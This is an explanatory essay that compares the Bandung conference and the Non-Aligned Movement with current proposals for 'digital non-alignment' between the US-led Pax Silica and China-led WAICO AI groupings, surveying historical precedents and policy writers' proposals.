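# The Non-Aligned Movement and Bandung as models for digital non-alignment in AI

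## What non-alignment was, from Bandung in 1955 to Belgrade in 1961 and after

Non-alignment was the policy of states that joined neither the American nor the Soviet military bloc during the Cold War, but took an active part in world politics and dealt with both sides. Writers in India, Africa, Indonesia, Latin America and Europe now propose that countries take the same approach to American and Chinese artificial intelligence, and some call this digital non-alignment. By the summer of 2026, the United States led a group of AI partners called Pax Silica, and China had launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai.

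The proposals mostly concern the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, many of them former colonies. Some also address middle powers, states with significant economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China on their own. Both groups depend on others for much of the AI stack: chips, data centres and cloud services, models, and the applications built on them. A country's exposure depends partly on the type of model it uses. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses, so the developer can withdraw access. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, provided they have the chips.

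The historical side of the comparison usually rests on two conferences, which popular accounts tend to merge.

### Bandung, April 1955

The prime ministers of Burma, Ceylon, India, Indonesia and Pakistan invited 24 other Asian and African governments to a conference in Bandung, Indonesia, from 18 to 24 April 1955. The participants included allies of both sides in the Cold War. Turkey belonged to NATO and had just signed the Baghdad Pact with Iraq. Pakistan, Thailand and the Philippines belonged to SEATO, an alliance the United States had organised in South-East Asia the year before. Communist China, which had a treaty of alliance with the Soviet Union, sent its premier, Zhou Enlai. A few delegations, led by India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru, argued for staying out of both camps, but according to BlackPast's *The Asian-African (Bandung) Conference*, most of the governments present sided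 explicitly with the United States.

Because the delegates disagreed this much and had to agree unanimously, they produced a careful text. The *Final Communiqué of the Asian-African conference of Bandung* (1955), reproduced in full in "The World and Japan" Database, ends with ten principles. Most of them restate United Nations Charter principles such as sovereignty, racial equality, non-interference and the peaceful settlement of disputes. The fifth and sixth concern blocs. Principle 5 upholds each nation's right to defend itself "singly or collectively", in conformity with the Charter. Under principle 6(a), states should abstain from using collective defence arrangements "to serve the particular interests of any of the big powers", and under 6(b) every country should abstain from putting pressure on others. The text did not require any state to leave a pact. Turkey or Pakistan could cite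 principle 5 to defend its alliances, which Nehru could still criticize under 6(a).

The economic part of the communiqué is longer and gets less attention. The delegates welcomed foreign capital and said that outside aid had made "a valuable contribution" to development in some of their countries. They promised one another experts, training and demonstration equipment. They recommended joint action to stabilise commodity prices and urged members to process raw materials before exporting them. On nuclear energy, the advanced technology of the day, they asked for the International Atomic Energy Agency to be set up quickly, with adequate Asian and African representation on its executive, and advised governments to take full advantage of the training offered by the nuclear powers. They wanted access to the great powers' technology and a share in governing it, and made no plan to build a separate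 supply. They also said that they did not intend to form a regional bloc.

### Belgrade, September 1961

The Non-Aligned Movement came out of a different set of meetings from Bandung. In July 1956 Nehru met Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt on the Adriatic island of Brioni, and many accounts date the Movement from there. The historian Lorenz Lüthi disputes this in *Non-Alignment, 1946–1965*. He argues that Nehru regarded Brioni as a friendly visit, did not think he had started a movement, and for four years opposed the larger conference that Tito and Nasser wanted. India already had a successful non-aligned policy of its own. Abraham (2008), in *From Bandung to NAM*, argues that this success is why India's decision to join needs explaining, and attributes the decision more to contingent politics than to the intellectual appeal of non-alignment.

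Tito and Nasser sent their proposal for a conference to the heads of 21 states in April 1961. A preparatory meeting in Cairo that June had to settle whom to invite, and some delegates wanted to keep out countries that were non-aligned in name only. Homer A. Jack, in *Belgrade*, a pamphlet by an American peace campaigner who attended the conference as an observer, reproduces the five criteria they adopted. In substance they are:

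1. The country should follow an independent policy based on non-alignment and on the coexistence of states with different political and social systems, or show a trend towards one.
2. It should consistently support movements for national independence.
3. It should not belong to a multilateral military alliance "concluded in the context of great power conflicts".
4. If it has a bilateral military agreement with a great power, or belongs to a regional defence pact, the parties should not have concluded it deliberately in that context.
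5. If it has granted military bases to a foreign power, it should not have made the concession in that context.

Three of the five criteria deal with alliances, military agreements and bases. None of the five mentions trade, loans, aid or technology, so a government could get all its tractors, turbines and engineers from one superpower and still qualify. The military criteria were also loose, because they depended on why a state had signed an agreement. Ethiopia hosted an American communications base and Morocco still had American airfields, yet both took part in the Belgrade conference.

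The Belgrade conference met from 1 to 6 September 1961, with 25 full participants and three Latin American observers. Nigeria, Togo and Upper Volta had publicly turned down invitations. The participants declared that they did not wish to form a new bloc, and they created no machinery for consultation, although Ceylon's prime minister, Sirimavo Bandaranaike, had asked for some. Sixty-five years later the Movement has about 120 members and still no permanent secretariat. According to *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile by NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, thirty-five heads of state attended the Movement's summit in 2012 and ten attended in 2016.

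Belgrade also tested the members' independence immediately. On the eve of the conference, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear weapons tests. About two-thirds of the leaders mentioned this in their speeches, several with open dismay, yet their joint declaration only asked all countries to observe a moratorium. Jack, who was sympathetic to them, thought they would have been much more outspoken if the West had tested first. He lists several explanations that were circulating, including fear of a powerful neighbour and a wish not to cut ties with the possible winner of the Cold War. Either would mean that these governments still had to take the blocs' power into account despite staying outside them. Nehru had told the delegates that "we do not control the strings of the world" and warned them against overrating themselves.

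### How Bandung became the birthplace

Tito was not at Bandung, since Yugoslavia is in Europe, and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana stayed at home. Common accounts still treat Bandung as the event that led to Belgrade. The National's anniversary article *How a conference in Indonesia 70 years ago formed the bedrock for...* (2025) says Bandung laid the foundations of the Movement through the efforts of Nehru, Nasser, Tito, Nkrumah and Indonesia's Sukarno.

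The American political scientist Robert Vitalis has argued that the Movement's birth at Bandung is a myth. He points out that most of the governments there were aligned, and that the Asian-African and non-aligned projects later competed with each other. Bandung became known as the Movement's birthplace, he argues, only through the work of later writers and diplomats. Stolte (2025), in *(Mis)remembering Bandung at 70*, quotes Vitalis calling the legend "the Paul Revere's ride of our postcolonial age". Revere's ride in 1775 is famous largely because of a poem that embellished it, and Sukarno quoted that poem in his opening speech at Bandung. Stolte, a historian at Leiden, dates the rewriting mainly to the 1970s, when the Movement was at its height.

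Other historians also describe a rivalry. Lüthi (2020) writes in *Non-Alignment* that non-alignment became the antagonist of Asian-African internationalism between 1961 and 1965. A second Bandung would have included China, which the Belgrade criteria excluded. The attendance lists are more mixed evidence of rivalry. Fifteen of the 25 full participants at Belgrade had also been represented at Bandung, but China, Japan, Pakistan, Turkey, Thailand and the Philippines were among the Bandung participants absent from Belgrade.

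Vitalis is right about the composition of Bandung, but the break between Bandung and Belgrade was not complete. Stolte notes that Nehru and others did advocate non-alignment at Bandung. At Nehru's suggestion, the Brioni communiqué of 1956 endorsed the ten Bandung principles, so the connection predates the 1970s. The claim that the movement descended from Bandung came later. In a document on its working methods, the Non-Aligned Movement (1996) calls the Bandung principles its "foundation", and *Members and other participants*, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, lists them beside the Cairo criteria as conditions of admission. Anyone who borrows from this history has to choose between a broad meeting open to the allies of both superpowers and a club that screened its members for military ties.

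### Neutrality and multi-alignment

Non-alignment differed from neutrality, a state's legal or declared position of staying out of other states' wars. The 1907 Hague Conventions give neutral states rights and duties, but non-alignment has no such standing in treaty or customary law, as the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes. A non-aligned government could take sides on Algeria, apartheid or Cuba, and most did. Tito and Nehru had insisted in a joint statement in December 1954 that their policy was "positive, active and constructive", and at Belgrade Nkrumah called "negative neutralism" impracticable and even dangerous. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia accepted that the participants were neutral, but only in the Cold War itself.

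Multi-alignment means joining several partnerships at once, choosing whichever are useful on each issue, even when the partners are rivals of one another. Present-day India is the usual example, since it belongs both to the Quad, with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to BRICS, with China and Russia. Non-aligned states in 1961 kept their distance from both Cold War alliances, but many of their governments were already practising something close to multi-alignment in their economic dealings.

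### Playing suppliers against each other

At Belgrade, Norodom Sihanouk of Cambodia denied the common charge that the non-aligned countries gained influence "by shamelessly exploiting the rivalry between the two nuclear blocs". Jack thought some exploitation was probably inevitable, and for poor countries that needed capital and machinery it was a large part of the policy's value.

Egypt's attempt to finance a high dam at Aswan is the best-known case. In September 1955 Nasser announced a purchase of Soviet-bloc arms through Czechoslovakia. Three months later, to limit Moscow's influence, the United States offered a grant of $56 million for the first stage of the dam, and Britain offered $14 million. The World Bank was prepared to lend another $200 million if both grants went ahead. Up to this point, Egypt had benefited from the rivalry. Nasser then haggled over the conditions, and in May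 1956 he recognised communist China, while opposition to the grant grew in Congress. On 19 July the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, withdrew the offer. Britain then withdrew its own, which also ended the World Bank's offer.

A week later Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, partly to pay for the dam, and by November Britain, France and Israel had invaded Egypt. Moscow agreed only at the end of 1958 to lend about $100 million for the first stage, and it added about $225 million in 1960 for the second. Work began in January 1960 and finished in 1970. Egypt got its dam because a second supplier could build one and wanted the prestige. But it waited more than two years for the replacement loan, with a war in between, and then relied on a single power for finance, turbines and engineers. Washington had also shown that a supplier can treat bargaining as disloyalty and leave.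 The Western package was fragile too, because one lender's withdrawal ended all three offers.

India's steel plants went better. In the late 1950s the Indian state built three, each designed for about a million tonnes a year: Rourkela with West German firms, Bhilai with the Soviet Union and Durgapur with a British consortium. The Soviet Union lent about $135 million for Bhilai at 2.5 per cent interest, well below commercial rates, and Western governments had a reason not to leave Indian industry to the Soviets. India owned all three plants, and each could run without the others, so a quarrel with one partner would not have stopped production at the other two. Steelmaking was also a mature technology that several countries could supply at full quality and that Indian engineers could learn.

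India had less bargaining power over a fourth plant, Bokaro. It asked the United States for roughly $500 million. President Kennedy was in favour, but many in Congress objected to financing a state-owned plant, and Nehru withdrew the request in 1963. Like Egypt, India could still fall back on another supplier, and the Soviet Union provided a credit of about $210 million in 1965. But with no other serious offer, India had to accept more of the supplier's terms. Soviet planners insisted on their own designs and pushed aside the Indian consulting firm that had prepared the project.

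Chinese troops attacked India across the Himalayan border on 20 October 1962, and nine days later Nehru asked Washington for weapons. Transport aircraft began delivering infantry arms within days. On 19 November, as Indian defences collapsed in the north-east, he wrote to Kennedy twice, asking for twelve squadrons of fighters with American crews and two squadrons of bombers. China declared a ceasefire before Kennedy had to decide. In December the United States and Britain agreed on $120 million of emergency military aid, with the cost to be shared between Washington and the Commonwealth.

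Nehru maintained that none of this affected non-alignment. *The Testing of Non-Alignment* quotes his assurance that the countries helping India "do not expect us to leave that policy", and also cites Yugoslav support for his position. No one made India sign an alliance, but American and British envoys took the opportunity to press Nehru into talks with Pakistan over Kashmir, which he had not wanted. Moscow, in the middle of the Cuban missile crisis, at first leaned towards China. Six non-aligned states met in Colombo that December and offered mediation, but they did not condemn China and had no arms to send. During the invasion, India could not hold out for better offers from rival powers.

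Non-alignment served India better after the 1962 war. India had agreed to buy Soviet MiG-21 fighters shortly before the war, and it strengthened its military ties with Moscow afterwards while still taking American aid. When India and Pakistan fought in September 1965, Washington stopped arms deliveries to both. This was a cut-off, in which a supplier state stops another country's access to a technology it depends on. It hurt Pakistan more because Pakistan, an American ally, had equipped its forces largely from American stocks. India's range of suppliers had helped little in the first weeks of the 1962 war, but it helped considerably in 1965, by which time India had developed it further.

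In the 1970s the economic dispute between rich and poor countries took over the Movement's agenda, and its members tried to bargain as a group. The historian Jürgen Dinkel's *The Non-Aligned Movement and the North-South Conflict* treats the Movement as essential to the history of both that dispute and the Cold War. Oil exporters nearly quadrupled the price of crude between October 1973 and January 1974, which suggested that producers of raw materials could dictate terms. Algeria, which then chaired the Movement, obtained a special session of the UN General Assembly, and on 1 May 1974 the Assembly adopted a declaration on a New International Economic Order. Its supporters wanted better and steadier commodity prices, control over foreign companies, and easier access to technology.

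Few of these demands were met. UN officials had proposed a $6 billion fund to stabilise commodity prices. In 1980 governments agreed on a $750 million fund instead, and the agreement came into force only in 1989. Talks on a code of conduct for technology transfer ran from the late 1970s to 1985 without producing one. Copper and jute producers could not raise prices as oil exporters had, and expensive oil hurt most of the Movement's own members. The Movement also had no competing Soviet offer to use in bargaining with the Western economies, which bought the commodities and owned most of the patents. The Soviet government held that colonialism had caused the South's poverty and that the Soviet Union therefore owed nothing, and it had little to offer in place of Western markets. After 1982 the debt crisis led governments to negotiate with their creditors individually.

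Members of the movement complained that they read about one another through Reuters, Agence France-Presse, Associated Press and United Press International, so they created the Non-Aligned News Agencies Pool as an alternative source. In January 1975 the Yugoslav agency Tanjug began relaying reports from about a dozen national agencies, and ministers meeting in New Delhi formally established the Pool in July 1976. The participating agencies bore their own costs, so the scheme was cheap and needed no great power's consent. Dozens more joined, but most were government agencies, and much of what they sent was official statements and ministers' speeches, which editors had little reason to print. Newspapers in member countries kept getting most of their foreign news from the Western agencies, and the Pool faded away in the 1990s.

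## What writers mean by digital non-alignment

Calls for a digital version of the Movement began before the current AI boom. In June 2020, OECD talks on taxing digital platforms broke down, although almost 140 governments had formally taken part. The following week, Juan Ortiz Freuler (2020) argued in *The case for a digital non-aligned movement*, an essay for openDemocracy, that those with little to lose should "stick together and act as a block". He repeated the call that September in *TikTok, Trump and the Need for a Digital Non-Aligned Movement*, after the US government had turned against the Chinese-owned video app. Both essays were mainly about platforms, taxes and the risk that the web would split.

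Writers on AI have since used the phrase for four different policies. Some want governments to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers, and some want them to buy from a third source. Others propose a coalition whose members together hold the whole AI stack, and still others propose a shared stack made of open components. Most of these texts are opinion pieces arguing for policies that nobody has yet tried at the proposed scale.

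### Buying from both sides

Tuhu Nugraha, a digital business specialist at the Indonesia Applied Economy & Regulatory Network, argued for mixed suppliers twice in 2026. Nugraha wrote *AI Sovereignty and the Global South’s Third Way* for Modern Diplomacy after drone strikes had damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Nugraha argues that governments should spread their computing, data and security tools over several suppliers, because a full domestic stack is unrealistic for most of them. Nugraha's test is whether payments, identity checks and public services keep running, even in reduced form, when a supplier fails. Nugraha accepts reliance on imported chips for years to come, provided that the state controls its strategic data, public digital systems and regulatory standards.

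In Modern Diplomacy's *Digital Cold War*, prompted by China's order that Meta undo its purchase of the AI start-up Manus, Nugraha gave governments three tasks:

- List which cloud providers and models their critical systems rely on, and where sensitive data sits.
- Train regulators, company boards and universities to judge what they are buying.
- Bargain with suppliers together, since most countries have little leverage alone.

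Nugraha takes from the Movement the refusal to become an instrument of someone else's bloc, and applies it to cloud services, models, data, computing power and standards. The advice on suppliers is close to what India did with its steel plants. Joint bargaining has a poorer record, since the Movement's members tried it in the 1970s and won little.

Latin American writers use the term in much the same way. LatinAmerican Post's *Latin America’s Digital Non-Alignment Gains Ground in the AI Crossfire* draws on interviews with officials in the magazine Americas Quarterly. The officials compared the American programme for exporting complete AI stacks to a "digital Monroe Doctrine", after the nineteenth-century policy that claimed the hemisphere as Washington's sphere of influence. They were also wary of China, saying that a government that bought a whole Chinese system would depend on Beijing for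 updates and patches instead.

The article's main example is LatamGPT, a regional language model led by CENIA, a Chilean research centre. Latin American institutions choose its training data, and its computing hardware comes from Amazon's cloud, Huawei's cloud and regional providers. The article also proposes a consortium that would share scarce processors and datasets and buy jointly, so that a supplier could not force an exclusive contract on one country. Some governments in the region have less freedom to mix suppliers than others. Mexico shares a 2,000-mile border with the United States, and Washington regards Chinese infrastructure in Mexico as a security problem. Using several suppliers also protects a project only if its engineers can move the work from one cloud to another.

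### India as a third supplier

In February 2026, as New Delhi hosted the India-AI Impact Summit, a public policy professional writing for NDTV presented India as the alternative to both powers. India offers digital public infrastructure, which is a set of shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies build their own services. India's systems include Aadhaar for identity and UPI for payments. According to the article, India had signed cooperation agreements with more than twenty countries in two years, and Kenya, Tanzania, Ethiopia, Sierra Leone, The Gambia and Lesotho were working with it to reproduce parts of the system. Cuba and Laos had agreed to adopt or adapt its digital document store. For AI, the writer points to BharatGen, a government-funded programme of models that other states could run locally.

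The writer compares this with the relief the Movement once gave countries caught between the superpowers. But the Movement supplied very little. The closest precedent is its pool of news agencies, which never displaced the Western agencies. India's systems start from a better position because over a billion people in India already use them.

They also cover only part of what a country needs for AI. An identity register or a payment network can carry AI services, but it does not replace the chips or the most capable models. India, their supplier, is not outside the blocs either. It signed the Pax Silica declaration during the same summit, according to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way*. Even so, another seller can improve the terms for a buyer. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts both the Gulf states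 and India among the suppliers that are widening the Global South's choices.

### A coalition that holds the stack between its members

In ThePrint's *India’s best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026), Alicia García Herrero and Soumitra Dutta point out that India imports all its graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. García Herrero is an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, and Dutta directs the Portulans Institute. They wrote in June 2026, after an American government order had led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide. In their view, only the United States and China can afford a complete AI stack, and a national laboratory building frontier models is out of reach for nearly every other country, including India.

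García Herrero and Dutta propose dividing the work. Taiwan and South Korea would host the computing power, and the Gulf states would provide energy. Europe would contribute regulation and basic research. Brazil and Indonesia would offer large consumer markets, and India would supply much of the data, engineering talent and experience of deploying systems at scale. They call the result "collective programmable sovereignty". They say the group's combined output would exceed that of the United States, which would let it negotiate with AI companies as the European Union did when American firms adopted its data-protection rules.

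Europe produces more than half of that combined output, so the total depends on Europe joining. The data-protection precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the EU could impose its rules thanks to an existing single market and common body of law, and the proposed coalition would have neither.

García Herrero and Dutta make the link to non-alignment in the title of their Nikkei Asia piece, *The AI cold war needs a nonaligned movement*. Their companion article in ThePrint does not use the word "non-aligned". In the Nikkei piece, they dismiss both protesting against American power and trying to outspend it. Their proposed membership list would not have met the Belgrade criteria, because South Korea is an American treaty ally, most EU states belong to NATO, and Taiwan relies on American arms. The list looks more like Bandung's, but García Herrero and Dutta want something close to the bloc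 that the governments at Bandung disclaimed.

### A shared open stack

Martin Tisné agrees that no middle power can own everything, but wants countries to share components instead of dividing them up. In *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (Le Grand Continent, 2026), he proposes a global stack built around models that anyone may use, study, modify and share. Each government would sort the layers into those it must control at home, those it can share, and those where the cost of replacing a foreign supplier outweighs the risk of keeping it. Tisné would put public money into open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers, and into trusted ways of sharing data such as medical records.

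The argument depends on Tisné's claim that models of similar ability are becoming interchangeable, so for most public uses the value lies in good local data and the finished application. If so, a country could do without the very best model. This is more plausible for a farm advice service than for cyber defence, where a state may face an attacker with a stronger model.

Tisné describes the historical Movement as an effort to stay neutral, a description its leaders rejected. Tisné says that the new version goes further by building many partnerships, but many governments in the old Movement had those too. Tisné's proposal adds a common product that the members would build and maintain together.

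An older civil-society project, the Non-Aligned Tech Movement, also favours open technology, for more radical reasons. The media scholar Ulises Mejias called for such a movement in a September 2020 Al Jazeera article, which is listed in the University of Melbourne's *Ulises Ali Mejías*. Mejias and Nick Couldry had developed the idea of data colonialism, in which platforms take personal and cultural data from people, especially in the Global South, and turn it into a commodity. Couldry is a member of the movement, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Re-networking digital infrastructure* (2025).

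Supporters of digital non-alignment differ on how far to rely on governments. Ortiz Freuler (2025), in *Re-networking digital infrastructure*, describes two strands. Supporters of the first follow the 1961 model and want states outside the centre of power to regain control of networks, data and the production of knowledge. Those in the second rely on unions, platform cooperatives and decentralised networks, and some of them doubt that states should govern the internet at all. Ortiz Freuler leaves open whether the movement should seek shared control of the big platforms' vantage points or destroy them. The Movement of 1961 offers no guidance to the second strand, since its members were governments that guarded their sovereignty closely.

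In *Building a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement*, Ingrid Schneider, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, returns the focus to governments and includes Europe. Schneider defines digital non-alignment as some cooperation with China and the United States without fully aligning with either. Europe and the Global South would set open technical standards, promote local control of data and infrastructure, develop technology together, and diversify their suppliers. Schneider prefers small models for particular sectors to ever larger general ones, and wants Germany and the EU to help other states enforce rules against large platforms. Part of the reason is American pressure, for which Schneider cites India's delay of a digital services tax and Canada's decision to abandon one.

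Europe is an awkward heir to Bandung because European powers had recently ruled many of the countries represented there. Schneider acknowledges this in the essay and says Europe would have to share power and resources, but does not specify how much or who would decide.

### African writers

Kambale Musavuli, an analyst at the Center for Research on the Congo-Kinshasa, makes the most direct African appeal to this history in *Digital Bandung* (2025). The article starts with an American trade agreement with Malaysia that requires data to flow across borders and bars digital taxes that discriminate against American companies. Musavuli fears that other poor countries will get the same terms. Musavuli cites Kwame Nkrumah's argument that formal independence does little to protect a country when outsiders run its economy, and applies it to the Congo, which supplies much of the cobalt used in electronics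 but receives little of the profit.

Musavuli wants African countries to negotiate together, build data centres and cloud services under African control, and adapt open-weight models to African languages. The models he names come from Chinese companies and from OpenAI. He also favours scientific cooperation with the BRICS countries, which include China. Cooperating with China would be odd in a movement modelled on Belgrade, but it suits the name he chose, since China was at Bandung. He wrongly says that Latin American leaders were there too.

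In *Non-Alignment Is Not Neutrality* (2026), the South African entrepreneur Daki Nkanyane defends non-alignment without invoking the Movement. He discusses technology and data alongside minerals, debt and security, and does not single out AI. Like Nasser over Aswan, he reasons that suppliers who are sure of a customer have less reason to compete. He wants every large agreement to include minimum terms on local production and skills transfer, and wants African states to bargain as a group over digital infrastructure. He warns that without domestic capacity, non-alignment only postpones concessions. An op-ed in the Mail & Guardian describes the "core Bandung dilemmas" as returning for Africa, but it is about the wider world order.

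Other writers on African AI reject or question a choice between the United States and China, but use different vocabulary. Jili (2026), in *Building AI on African Terms*, describes a debate about digital sovereignty and continued dependence on both countries. Pillai, who runs a South African technology company, warns that an organisation's choice of stack will become its "geopolitical anchor". Okolo (2026), in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future*, examines how the two powers compete for influence by supporting African AI. An allAfrica op-ed recommends learning from both models but leans towards China's. Counting all of these as calls for a new Non-Aligned Movement would overstate support for one. They show a wide demand for alternatives, which a government could meet in several ways.

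### The dispute over the word

Some writers want much the same policies but would drop the name "non-alignment". Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, says that AI is too interconnected for India to aim for autonomy. IANS's *India must build ‘strategic agency’ in AI, not just autonomy* (2026) reports that she prefers "strategic agency", the ability to shape options and standards and to make choices that others must take seriously. She would have India build this through domestic research and manufacturing and through partners in Europe, Singapore and the Gulf. These partners overlap with those in García Herrero and Dutta's coalition, but Rao puts India's own capability at the centre.

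Rami Niranjan Desai of the India Foundation departs further from the tradition. In *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, written for the Pacific Forum, Desai wants India to move beyond traditional non-alignment to "networked strategic autonomy" inside the American-led group. Desai supports membership because it eases access to advanced chips, but worries that India might supply data, workers and customers while Western companies keep the designs and the factories. Desai also worries that Indian firms that obey Indian export law might still break American law.

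Desai contrasts this policy with disengagement and "cautious equidistance", but Nehru's India had three foreign-built steel plants and was hardly disengaged. The policy departs from Nehru's by joining Pax Silica, a group led by one of the rivals. The 1961 criteria do not settle whether a non-aligned country can do this, because Pax Silica is not a military pact.

Naveed R. Khan, an academic in Malaysia writing in a Pakistani newspaper, argues in *Will AI tear down the wall or build another?* (2026) that a state's diplomatic neutrality is largely rhetorical once its institutions run on one country's chips, cloud and models. Khan recommends "strategic multi-alignment": regional computing centres, a legal right to change suppliers, and contracts that let a government take its data elsewhere. The article ends by redefining "technological non-alignment" as avoiding technological dependence. Apart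 from the label, Khan's proposal is close to Nugraha's programme, and its requirement that data be portable addresses the weakness of simply having two suppliers.

Khan also doubts the Cold War comparison, since American and Chinese companies share a semiconductor industry that runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, which he wrote with Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature behind the comparison and sets out many ways to challenge it. Buying from several suppliers makes sense whether or not there is a new cold war, but a movement that defines itself against two blocs depends more on the comparison.

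These choices can be described without the term "non-alignment". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a Chatham House paper by Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), lists four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, pool resources with similar countries, or hedge by combining suppliers. Nugraha's policy is hedging, and the coalition and the shared open stack are forms of pooling. The paper treats alignment with a superpower as a reasonable option for some countries, while advocates of non-alignment rule it out.

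### Whether a coalition could hold together

Critics of a large coalition doubt that its members want the same things. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, classifies countries by what they can do and what their governments want from AI. Most African Union members put development first. The ASEAN countries of South-East Asia try to balance outside rules, while India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia seek technological and regulatory autonomy. Pacific and Caribbean island states work mostly through regional and multilateral bodies. Countries' resources also differ greatly. By one count the report cites, all of Africa has about 260 data centres, while the United States has more than 4,400.

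Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become an organised "third pole" in the near term. They expect looser cooperation on issues such as the price of computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They are at a Chinese university and published in the month China launched WAICO, which a strong third group might rival. But supporters of a digital non-aligned movement see the same divisions. Nugraha warned in his earlier article that mistrust within the Global South could leave the idea as just a slogan, and Nkanyane calls fragmentation the main obstacle to non-alignment in Africa.

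The Fudan report is about the Global South, while García Herrero and Dutta's coalition also includes Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. The members' differing interests are a weakness in the plan, though their differing abilities are not, because García Herrero and Dutta chose members that could supply what the others lack. According to Brookings, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France had at first opposed it, so even Europe was divided. India, the proposed anchor of the coalition, had signed in February. Including Taiwan also creates a diplomatic difficulty, because India, Brazil, Indonesia and the Gulf states all recognise Beijing and would have to explain the partnership to it.

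García Herrero and Dutta propose that complementary economies coordinate while staying in the world market, and build alternatives they could start using if a supplier cut them off. They say they are not asking anyone to break with American or Chinese technology. They cite a new Indian-French working group on AI governance as a modest start. Brookings gives them some support by observing that middle powers fall back on a framework led by Washington when they have not built their own.

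This explains why countries might join, but not why they would stay under pressure. If each member holds a layer the others lack, one departure can stop the whole system, as happened with the Western offers to fund the Aswan dam. The article does not specify what members would owe a partner that Washington or Beijing threatened, or who would pay for the spare capacity.

Nugraha answers the same objection by proposing that countries start from shared vulnerabilities, such as dependence on particular models and weak procurement standards, without requiring political unity. The sceptics Cai and Guan predict nearly the same thing. Tisné asserts that France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco have more in common on AI than divides them, but offers little evidence. However, his shared open stack would depend less on governments staying committed than the coalition would. If one left and stopped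 paying for new models, the others would keep those they had already downloaded.

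## Whether a country can stay outside both AI blocs, or join both

By the autumn of 2026 one country, Kazakhstan, had joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and more than a hundred had joined neither. A country can therefore do either, but for how long depends on what each group asks of its members and whether the United States acts on its warnings against belonging to both.

### What the members sign

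Pax Silica is based on a series of political declarations. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the first, the Pax Silica Declaration, in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. TechCentral, a South African news site, counted 24 that month and listed Taiwan separately as a "non-signatory participant", which may explain the difference.

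Signatories of the Pax Silica declaration "encourage efforts to partner" on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models, according to Gizmodo's *Trump administration wants to achieve Pax Silica through AI*. Before the EU joined, France and several other member states asked whether the declaration would limit their freedom to set export controls and screen foreign investment. The European Commission consulted the State Department and concluded that the text was a political statement with no legal force, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Countries that join get access to shared investment projects. The State Department said in March that it intended to work with Congress to put $250 million into a fund for critical minerals.

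In June 2026, thirty-five countries, some of them outside Pax Silica, signed a second text, a statement on "AI opportunity". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

The third text, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, comes closest to a security agreement. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that it is meant to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. Only ten countries signed: the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

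WAICO is a more conventional international organisation, with a founding treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the treaty on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives WAICO's purpose as international cooperation and global governance on AI, and mentions no specific duties for members. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source development. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, says membership carries no binding commitments.

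Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records the ceremonies. By 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, according to 曹 and 孙's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China's legislature had ratified the treaty three days earlier, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports, making China the first member to do so. The spokesman promised practical cooperation and training for Global South countries, but said the organisation was still being set up.

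On these counts, more than a hundred of the UN's 193 members belong to neither group, even if the EU's signature covers all 27 of its member states. Most of the proposed members of García Herrero and Dutta's coalition are in Pax Silica, but Indonesia and Brazil are in WAICO. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, names Brazil among WAICO's founders.

### Washington's warning and Beijing's reply

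In August 2026 Reuters reviewed a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). In the draft, officials urged governments to "choose deliberately". They wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. They did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways".

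The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. The department declined to comment. Reuters, which saw the draft, places the most quoted line, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", in the letter, so governments did not accept that sentence when they joined. TechCentral attributes the line to the declaration.

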